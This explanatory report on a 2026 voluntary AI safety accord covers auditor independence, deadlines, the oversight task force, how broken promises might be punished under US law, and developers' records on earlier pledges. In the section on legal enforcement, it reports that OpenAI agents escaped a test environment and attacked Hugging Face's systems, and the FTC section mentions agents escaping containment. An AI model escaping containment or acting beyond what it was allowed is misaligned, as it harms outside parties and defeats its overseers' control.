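Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign the accord, although both had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft had agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models. Their absence also matters for other developers' models, because both companies sell access to such models through their cloud services, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic has promised to monitor the model in deployment, but Amazon, which runs the computers, has promised nothing under the accord.

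No foreign developer signed, although several had joined the Seoul commitments. This seriously limits how well the accord can prevent misuse, because someone whose request the signatories' models refuse can try a capable foreign model.

Business ties among the signatories also complicate Trump's idea that they would be "policing each other." Google owns part of Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to its fellow signatories and has invested in some of them. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but several of these companies are also partners, and investors and suppliers have a motive to keep quiet.

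### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The external audit is the only one of the four layers in which someone outside the company makes the judgement, so its value depends heavily on who conducts it. The accord does not define "independent" or set rules for who qualifies as an auditor.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An auditor usually checks a company's practices against a written standard by reading records, interviewing staff and testing samples. An evaluator tests the model itself, as Britain's AISI does when it has a model operate on a simulated network. An accounting firm could confirm that a developer runs its biological tests before every release and escalates the results properly, without knowing whether the tests are any good. Virologists could find that the tests are poor but miss that managers had ignored the last three results. The accord lets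 a company choose either an auditor or an evaluator, although it would need both to know whether its safeguards worked.

Financial auditing shows how much a definition of independence has to cover. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, so that managers don't choose who examines their figures. The auditor may not sell the same client various other services, such as designing its accounting systems, because it would be checking its own work. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms.

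The accord has no equivalent to any of these rules. Management may choose and pay the auditor, limit what it sees, and replace it the next year with a more agreeable one. A firm that helped design a company's safeguards may also assess them. Outside evaluators also often depend on developers for access to unreleased models, a problem accountants don't face to the same degree. A small evaluation firm that publishes a harsh finding about one developer may worry that others will deny it access.

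A company can commission a rigorous audit, and its board committee could adopt most of the Sarbanes-Oxley safeguards now without anyone's permission. But the company could also choose a lenient audit, and the public would have no easy way to tell which it was. This gap is a real problem, even though firms that sell AI audits have money at stake in any attempt to close it. Strict rules on who qualifies as an auditor would bring work to established firms and keep cheaper competitors out, so the particular rules a firm proposes deserve close scrutiny.

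### The Super Intelligence Force

The accord assigns no official to follow up on it. The Super Intelligence Force, which the administration set up in October 2026, is now responsible for that work and is due to report after 120 days, in early 2027.

Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's technology chief in 2025; Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the federal personnel office that year; and Andrew Ferguson, who also in 2025 became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, joined them when they met the signatories in December.

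Some of that experience is relevant. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies, from 2017 to 2020, and must know better than most people how much work it takes to make an auditor independent. As director of national intelligence, he also coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which leads the classified testing of models' hacking abilities. Stan lists nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the only part of the government known to test frontier models for biological risk. The task force may therefore hear less about biology than about hacking.

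In October the task force issued an instruction on reporting incidents, but it has no legal force of its own. Officials can compel a private company to hand over information only if Congress has given them the power to do so, and creating a task force does not give them that power. Individual members may have such powers in their own agencies, but they would have to use them there, within each statute's limits.

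A developer would still think hard before ignoring the task force. The government buys AI models, and in June it showed with Anthropic that it could use export controls against a developer. Officials with this influence can often get what they ask for without a legal right to it. But informal pressure depends on who is in office and their priorities at the time. It can push a company to do more than it promised, or fade without any announcement.

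### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which the White House published that evening on X. Stan's account lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What powers the team has, and whether an existing team counts |
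| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when it finishes |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far into the future the timeline may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum is, and whether the companies share one |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying | Whether the meeting takes place, and what the committee measures compliance against |

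The dates make the accord easier to check. Until December, a company that had done nothing could say it was working on it. From 1 January, a reporter can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will have missed a deadline it agreed to in front of White House officials. The companies have still not promised to name their auditors without being asked, and the roadmap is the only item they have to announce.

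Oddly, companies will hire their auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to write the standards for the controls that the auditors will examine. An auditor that starts in early January may have no standards to audit against. It could spend the month advising the company on what the standards should be, which would help the company, but the auditor would then be using standards it had helped to write.

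The board committee may meet to review compliance on or before the day the standards take effect. The auditor has no deadline, so the directors probably won't have an external report by then. A first meeting could still be useful, for example to settle what the auditor will examine and make clear that it answers to the directors. But reports of six board meetings in January would not mean that six companies had passed an audit.

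"Minimum internal standards" may prove to be the most important words on the list. They are the closest the signatories have come to agreeing that some controls are too weak, and a strict minimum would partly address the objection that auditors check only whether controls work as intended. But the standards are internal, so each company writes its own. In September the signatories agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices as models improve. Those meetings could produce a common minimum, which would let auditors compare developers. Neither the accord nor the December list sets a date for a common minimum.

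### How supporters and critics judge it

On the day of the accord, Zuckerberg said its aim was to give Americans and the companies' customers confidence that the technology works as its makers intend, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Pichai described the moment as "historic and consequential". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

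This defence has some merit. The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they compete for the same customers and staff. A developer that pays for audits and lets directors delay a launch may fall behind one that does neither, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A joint promise reduces the fear of falling behind, at least among those who sign. The signatories also moved from general promises to dates in about nine weeks, faster than most legislatures could have. And the structure is sensible, because if Congress later wanted to require outside audits, the companies would already have auditors, board committees and some experience of what goes wrong.

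Critics focus on who sets the standard. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump used similar language in praise, telling reporters that the companies would "self-police", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Duball likewise concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was staying with self-regulation. This description is a little unfair to the third layer, which brings in an outside auditor, but it fits the rest of that layer, since the company writes the controls, chooses the auditor and decides what to do about the report.

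The two sides disagree more about what will happen next than about the accord's wording. Its vagueness is tolerable if the accord is a first step, because the companies can tighten it as they learn what good controls look like. But if the accord takes the place of a law, the vagueness is permanent, which suits the companies very well. The December dates are modest evidence that it is a first step, since the signatories made more precise promises than they had in September. However, they accepted no new outside authority, which would have been harder to concede.

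People who want AI development to slow down have a different complaint. They worry about what companies are building, even if all the controls work as intended, so better auditing would not satisfy them. Hiscott and Hendrycks' newsletter also covered the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

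## Can a broken promise be punished under existing law?

The accord has no penalty of its own, so any punishment for breaking it has to come from laws written for other purposes. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing security laws would punish companies for negligence, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, as in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that lawyers have since filed a class action under a California statute on computer break-ins, which required a break-in but applies whether or not OpenAI had promised anything.

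Laws against deceiving customers and investors can apply before a model has hurt anyone, because a false statement may be enough to break them. But they punish the false statement, not the poor safety behind it.

Suppose that in late December 2026 one of the six signatories announces on its website that it has hired an independent external auditor, as it agreed to do by 31 December. In fact it has only talked to two firms. Once the deadline passes, the company has both broken its promise and made a false public statement. American law does little about the broken promise and much more about the false statement, so a company that quietly missed the deadline would face less legal risk than one that lied about meeting it.

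### Contract

A court will enforce a contract if the parties agreed to it, each gave or promised something in exchange, and the terms are definite enough for a judge to recognise a breach. A public pledge to a government is usually not enforceable as a contract because the government gives or promises nothing in exchange. Trump signed the accord but promised the companies nothing in its four layers, so they appear to have received nothing in return.

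Another signatory would have a slightly better argument. The six companies made the same promises in the same document, and one promise can be given in exchange for another. The signatory could say that it agreed to pay for audits only because the others did. It would still have to explain why Trump presented the accord as voluntary. The accord's failure to define "independent" would normally be a problem too, but it matters less in this example because a company that has hired no auditor has broken the promise however the word is defined.

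Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts can enforce a promise even if its maker received nothing in return, provided that the maker should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and not enforcing it would be unjust. The township of Ypsilanti, Michigan, made this argument against General Motors. It had given the company tax breaks for a car plant, and managers had spoken at public hearings about keeping people employed there. When GM decided to move production to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay. In *Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993), a Michigan appeals court reversed the order. The court reasoned that companies asking for tax breaks routinely talk about jobs, and that the township should not have taken such talk as a promise.

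The accord's wording is firmer than anything GM's managers said. But Ypsilanti had given up tax revenue, and the government does not seem to have given up anything comparable for the accord. Some members of Congress may have pressed less hard for a law because the companies had signed, but a court is unlikely to treat that as a loss it can remedy.

Customers have also struggled to enforce companies' public statements as contracts. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research after the September 11 attacks, although its website said it would limit what it shared. Passengers sued, and a federal court in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004) because they had not claimed to have read the policy and its wording left much to the airline's judgement.

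Even a claimant who won would probably get little. Courts normally award enough money to put the claimant where it would have been if the promise had been kept, and nobody has obviously lost money because an AI developer lacks an auditor. A judge could order the company to hire one, but courts prefer to award money and dislike supervising such orders. A large customer, such as a bank, can do better by writing the audit into its own purchase contract. It could then cancel its subscription or sue if the developer broke that term, whatever the accord's legal status.

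### Deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

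The false announcement fits this test well. "We have hired an independent auditor" is a plain factual claim that a reasonable reader would believe. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. The company would probably argue that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, not its auditor, but the signatories themselves wrote in the accord that the controls and audits would give customers confidence.

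A company that missed the deadline without lying about it would have a better defence, though not a complete one. The 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services as a practice that can mislead, and the FTC has brought many cases over broken privacy promises. The FTC would have to show that consumers understood the December commitment as a promise to them. That is harder to show for a promise in a White House post on X than for one on the page where people subscribe.

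The closest precedents involve two voluntary codes on personal data. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. From 2000, the Safe Harbor arrangement let an American company receive this data if it certified to the US Commerce Department every year that it followed a set of privacy principles. No company had to join, but the FTC could act against one that falsely claimed to belong, because it was deceiving the public. The European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, worked in much the same way from 2016 until the court struck it down in 2020.

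Many of the FTC's cases were simple. In October 2009 it announced settlements with six companies that still claimed to be Safe Harbor members after letting their certifications lapse. In its first Privacy Shield cases, in 2017, it charged three little-known firms, Decusoft, Tru Communication and Md7, with claiming to be certified when they had never completed the process. The FTC only had to compare these companies' claims with the Commerce Department's records, and did not need to show that any of them had mishandled data. A company that has talked to two auditors and hired neither is in nearly the same position as the three firms charged in 2017.

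There is no such record for the accord, because the companies did not promise to tell the government who their auditors are. The FTC can demand documents from a company it suspects, but it first needs a reason to be suspicious. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International. That would help, because an agency expecting a report would notice if none arrived.

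The FTC less often asked whether members of the data codes were following the rules. One exception was its 2019 complaint against RagingWire, a data-centre company. The FTC alleged that RagingWire had claimed membership after its certification lapsed and that, while it was a member, it had failed to verify each year that its statements about its privacy practices were accurate. A similar case under the accord would involve a company that hired an auditor but gave it almost nothing to examine. The FTC would find that much harder to prove than a failure to hire an auditor.

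Companies usually pay little or nothing for a first offence. Most companies in the data-code cases paid nothing and agreed to an order, typically lasting 20 years, not to make such false claims again. The Supreme Court also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that one of the agency's main powers to sue did not cover such payments. Penalties are larger when a company breaks an order, and can exceed $50,000 per violation.

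In 2011, Google settled FTC charges that it had used Gmail users' information to launch a social network, Buzz, contrary to its privacy promises and its claim to follow Safe Harbor. The following year it paid $22.5 million to resolve FTC charges that it had broken that settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 order. A signatory that lied about its auditor would therefore probably receive an order first and risk a large fine if it lied again.

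### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC was already investigating two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, when they signed the accord. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened an inquiry into both companies and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, over AI agents that escaped from their test environments (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

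Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The inquiry began in the summer, before the accord existed, so it was not opened to enforce the accord. It could also end without a charge. But a deception case depends on comparing what a company told customers with what its staff knew, and documents like these would allow that comparison.

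Ferguson is in an awkward position because he is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and Stan notes that he was in the room when the companies signed. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If a signatory lied about its auditor, Ferguson would have to decide whether to bring a case that might embarrass a programme he helps to run, and he might hesitate. But he will know the commitments well, and a call from the FTC chairman about a missing auditor would worry a company more than a call from most other members of the task force. A further complication is that a signatory might engage an organisation like METR as its outside evaluator.

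Trump has given little sign of how he sees the FTC's role. After the signing, he told reporters that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the FTC. Trump may have been thinking mainly of people who misuse models, in which case the omission means little for a company that deceives its customers.

Customers cannot sue under section 5 themselves, even if the FTC does nothing, but state attorneys general, and in many states customers, can sue under similar state laws. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed an activist to sue over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that the statements were part of a public debate and protected by the First Amendment. The court ruled that they were commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is false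 or misleading. California voters have since limited private suits to people who lost money or property. A subscriber to an AI model might try to meet that requirement by arguing that he would not have paid for the model if he had known that nobody was auditing it.

### False statements to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids misleading investors about a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a loss. The rule also covers shares in private companies. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million without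 listing its shares.

Companies often respond that a statement was too vague for anyone to rely on, a defence known as puffery. It succeeded in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, and devoted significant resources to compliance. Its code of ethics also included statements about integrity. In January 2016 the agency that runs Medicare found serious failures and stopped Cigna from enrolling new customers in certain plans. Cigna's share price fell and shareholders sued. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed their case because the statements were too generic for investors to reasonably rely on.

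Much of the accord is generic in the same way. Almost any company could claim "robust internal controls" in its annual report, whereas a claim to have hired an auditor is either true or false. The same court had earlier sided with investors who sued a Chinese solar-panel maker in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014). JinkoSolar's share prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and its environmental teams on duty around the clock. It did not disclose that, as the investors alleged, these measures were failing to prevent serious pollution. Those details were specific enough that they could reassure an investor, unlike Cigna's general remarks.

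Investors would probably find it harder to prove a loss than a false statement. They would have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out, and that the news about the auditor caused the fall. At a company as large as Google or Nvidia, that news might not move the price at all. If it came out alongside a serious hacking incident, the two sides would argue for years about how much of the drop was due to each.

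The law protects a company more when it promises to hire an auditor than when it claims to have hired one. In 1995 Congress protected listed companies from many private suits over forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. The protection applies if the company included meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false when it made it. A company that sincerely meant to hire an auditor and then ran out of time would probably be protected.

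A developer faces much stricter liability when it first offers shares to the public. It must file a registration statement, of which the prospectus is the main part. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material falsehood in that document even if it was an honest mistake. The Supreme Court called this liability "virtually absolute" in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983). Buyers usually don't have to show that they read the document, and if the price falls, the company has to prove that something else caused the fall. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, which gives the banks' lawyers a reason to ask for the auditor's contract. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which shields some forward-looking statements, does not protect those made in an initial public offering.

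In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" involving its chatbots, Duball reports. Such warnings help a company defend itself later, but only if what it warns of has not already happened. Google's parent company, Alphabet, discovered in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed the private data of users of its Google+ social network. In its next quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court in California allowed investors to pursue the claim that this was misleading, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer would invite a similar claim if it warned that it "may" fail to meet its safety commitments when it had already failed to hire an auditor.

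Investors who win under Rule 10b-5 generally recover the amount by which the falsehood inflated the price they paid. Under section 11, they recover roughly the difference between what they paid (capped at the offering price) and what the shares were worth when they sued or sold. The SEC can also seek fines and bar executives from running listed companies. These are much larger threats than an FTC order, and they may be the best reason to expect developers to be careful about what they say.

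### Directors' duties

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, developed the leading test. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information about compliance to the board. Later decisions settled that directors are liable if they made no such effort or if they consciously ignored the system's warnings. Bad judgement is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this perhaps the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

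Suing directors for failing to oversee safety became somewhat easier after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder obtained company records and found that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no record of hearing about warnings managers had received. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell's directors and officers later settled for $60 million.

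The accord's fourth layer would give AI companies the kind of board committee that Blue Bell lacked. This partly protects the directors, who can point to the committee as evidence that they tried to oversee safety. But a committee also produces minutes and reports that shareholders can often obtain. Delaware lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company records. The state narrowed that right in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and papers given to the board. The right still covers a safety committee's reports, but usually not engineers' emails.

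Suppose the committee at the company with no auditor meets on 28 January. A director asks for the auditor's name, and the head of safety replies that the contract is still unsigned. If the directors then have the public announcement corrected, the minutes will help them. If they move on to the next item, the minutes will show that they knew the company was misleading the public and let it continue, which comes close to bad faith. If nobody asks, a shareholder has a weaker case, because failing to ask at one meeting looks more like carelessness than bad faith.

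Another difficulty is that *Caremark* claims usually concern breaches of law, and breaking the accord is not in itself illegal. Delaware courts have been reluctant to punish directors for failing to monitor business risks, and for that reason one court in 2009 dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. A shareholder would have to rely on the laws against false statements, or persuade a court that safety is so central to an AI developer that the board must oversee it anyway. The company must also have suffered some harm, and any damages go to the company, not to the shareholder who sued or to the public.

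Delaware law doesn't cover every signatory. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. The following year Texas allowed listed companies, and some larger unlisted ones, to block such suits by shareholders who own less than a set stake, which can be as high as 3% of the shares. Very few investors own that much of a company as valuable as SpaceX.

### The government as a customer

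The federal government could write the audit promise into its own purchase contracts, and its payment for the model would supply the exchange that the accord lacks. If the supplier had no auditor, the agency could withhold payment or cancel the contract and claim its losses. Trump used purchasing this way in his July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to require that the language models they buy follow certain principles on political neutrality. If a supplier loses its contract for breaking those terms, it may have to pay the cost of removing its model. An agency could draft a similar clause about audits, but neither the accord nor the December list of deadlines mentions purchasing.

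The False Claims Act would also apply to a contract clause. It penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, and the penalty is up to three times the government's loss plus a fine for each claim. If a contract required an independent auditor and the company sent invoices while hiding that it had none, each invoice could count as a false claim. An employee who knew the truth could sue on the government's behalf and, if the case succeeded, usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This would make violations easier to detect, since employees would have a good reason to report them.

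In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million to settle a False Claims Act case. A former cybersecurity manager had alleged that the company misrepresented how well it complied with the cybersecurity terms of its government contracts. The main obstacle to such claims is the Supreme Court's holding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay. If an AI developer promised to have an auditor, and officials kept paying when they knew there was none, the developer could use that as strong evidence that the auditor did not matter to them.

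An agency can go further and suspend or debar a supplier, which generally shuts it out of new federal contracts across the government. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. The agency must decide whether the supplier is honest and responsible enough to deal with now, and under the regulations it may exclude a supplier only to protect the government, not to punish. A public lie about an audit could count against a company even if none of its contracts mentioned audits, although officials might not think it serious enough by itself.

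BP's case is a useful precedent. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts, citing the company's lack of business integrity in handling the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, after BP agreed to safety and ethics conditions, including annual reviews by an independent auditor. The agency had to approve the auditor, but the accord doesn't give anyone that power.

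The government would be reluctant to do this to a leading AI developer, because there are few of them and agencies can't easily replace a model they have built into their work. The threat could still be useful, since the task force includes the defense secretary (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), whose department buys more than any other. But the threat works only if the developer thinks the government could manage without its models.

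### What the signatories may agree among themselves

Antitrust law would not punish a company for failing to hire an auditor, but it limits how the other five companies can respond and what all six can agree to at their regular meetings on safety standards.

Courts read the Sherman Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints of trade. They condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without looking at the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition, and safety as such does not count in that weighing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because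 Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The companies can still do ordinary safety work together, such as sharing information about attacks, developing common tests for biological and cyber risks, and publishing a recommended standard for auditors. None of that stops them from competing on price or quality. They need to be more careful about how they make the rules and whom the rules hurt. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rule that would have approved plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied. The six companies could face similar antitrust claims if they wrote an audit standard that only very large developers could afford to meet, or one that treated openly published models as unsafe without good evidence.

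An agreement to slow down would carry the most legal risk. If the six companies agreed to release no new models for three months while auditors finished their work, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court could treat the companies as a cartel restricting output. The companies would say they had acted for safety, but the engineers lost with a similar argument. Each company can delay its own model for as long as it likes. The six can also jointly ask Congress to impose a delay on everyone, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

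The same law limits how far the signatories could go in "policing each other", as Trump put it. If the other five learned that one company had no auditor, any of them could say so in public, and Nvidia could decide by itself to stop selling that company chips. But if the five agreed to cut it off together, their agreement could be an illegal boycott. In the 1930s a group of American dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) and did not excuse the boycott on the ground that the copying was wrong. Later decisions have treated some boycotts less strictly, but a joint refusal to supply Nvidia's chips would be hard to defend because they matter so much to AI developers.

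A company that loses business because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute price-fixing and similar cartels as crimes. The White House's role in the accord would not protect the signatories. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme, but the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that only Congress could give such permission.

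One part of government may also object to an agreement that another part arranged. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a voluntary deal with California on vehicle emissions. Trump's Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies, then closed it the next year without taking action. The AI companies could reduce this risk by requesting a business review, in which the department states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department can change its mind later, and the letter does not stop private parties from suing.

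## Have AI companies kept their earlier promises?

A company that quietly breaks a safety promise faces few legal consequences, so academics, campaigners and reporters have done most of the checking. They have found that the leading American developers have done much of what they promised in 2023 and in Seoul, as far as the companies' own publications show, while many other signatories have done much less. Four of these leading developers have also weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not control a model's risks.

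### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red teams and whether its rewards for reporting software flaws cover its AI systems. A company earned a point if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that the answer was yes, but press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

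The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The study covered five of the six companies that later signed the 2026 accord, all except xAI:

| Company | All 30 questions | Red-teaming | Security of model weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
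| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 23% | 64% |

Companies did worst on protecting their unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, only because the abstract counts Palantir as zero and the results give it full marks. The commitment covers unreleased weights, so Meta's habit of publishing weights does not explain its zero. Secrecy about defences might explain low scores, but each of the three security practices in the study was documented by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

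Biological and cyber testing have no separate scores. One of the three red-teaming questions was whether a company's testers covered every danger on the 2023 list, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. The other 14 may still have done some biological or cyber testing, since a company that tested thoroughly for help with pathogens and hacking but published nothing on whether its model could copy itself would have failed. The results on the two simpler questions are more worrying, because only seven companies had documented any red-teaming by their own staff and only eight had documented any by outsiders.

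The study's main limitation is that it measures only what companies disclose. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not evidence that they were keeping their other commitments. A low score can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a promise to guard model weights made much sense for companies that mainly build on other developers' models.

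The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that make no such content got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is best read as a measure of how much evidence the companies had offered, and it is now two years old.

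### Newer grades and the Seoul deadline

The newest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

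These grades reflect how good the experts think a company's safety practices are, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D. Some of the 37 indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its views. One gives credit for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

Seven of the nine graded companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which required each to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had done so. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) had still not published one 16 months after the deadline. METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four more signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework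 covers AI that runs on devices. Publishing a framework was the easiest Seoul promise to check, and the companies that missed it seem to have faced few, if any, consequences.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their published frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that most of the measures in its framework were in operation, but the institute cannot verify such answers. Its experts found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. No company had used its current flagship model in a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a laboratory. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

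### A late report and a late framework

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised in 2023 to publish one for each significant new model the pledge covered. A short report followed about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AISI, had examined the model.

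The 2023 text sets no date for a safety report, so Google can argue that it kept the promise. But the text has no exception for experimental releases, and within days of the launch anyone could use the model for free, with no report on its risks to read first. The delay was short and probably did little harm. Still, if a company can decide that a release to the whole public doesn't yet count as a release, it can put off the report indefinitely.

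xAI missed a date that it had set itself. In February 2025, when the Seoul frameworks were due, it posted a draft that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. May came and went without any comment on the company's official channels, and the finished framework appeared on 20 August. In the meantime, in July, xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and runs the Center for AI Safety, answered critics by saying that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company had not published the results, so outsiders had to take his word for it.

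Whether xAI broke the Seoul commitments depends on whether a draft counts as a framework, and nobody has the authority to decide that. The content of the finished framework may matter more than the delay. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no procedure in it linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

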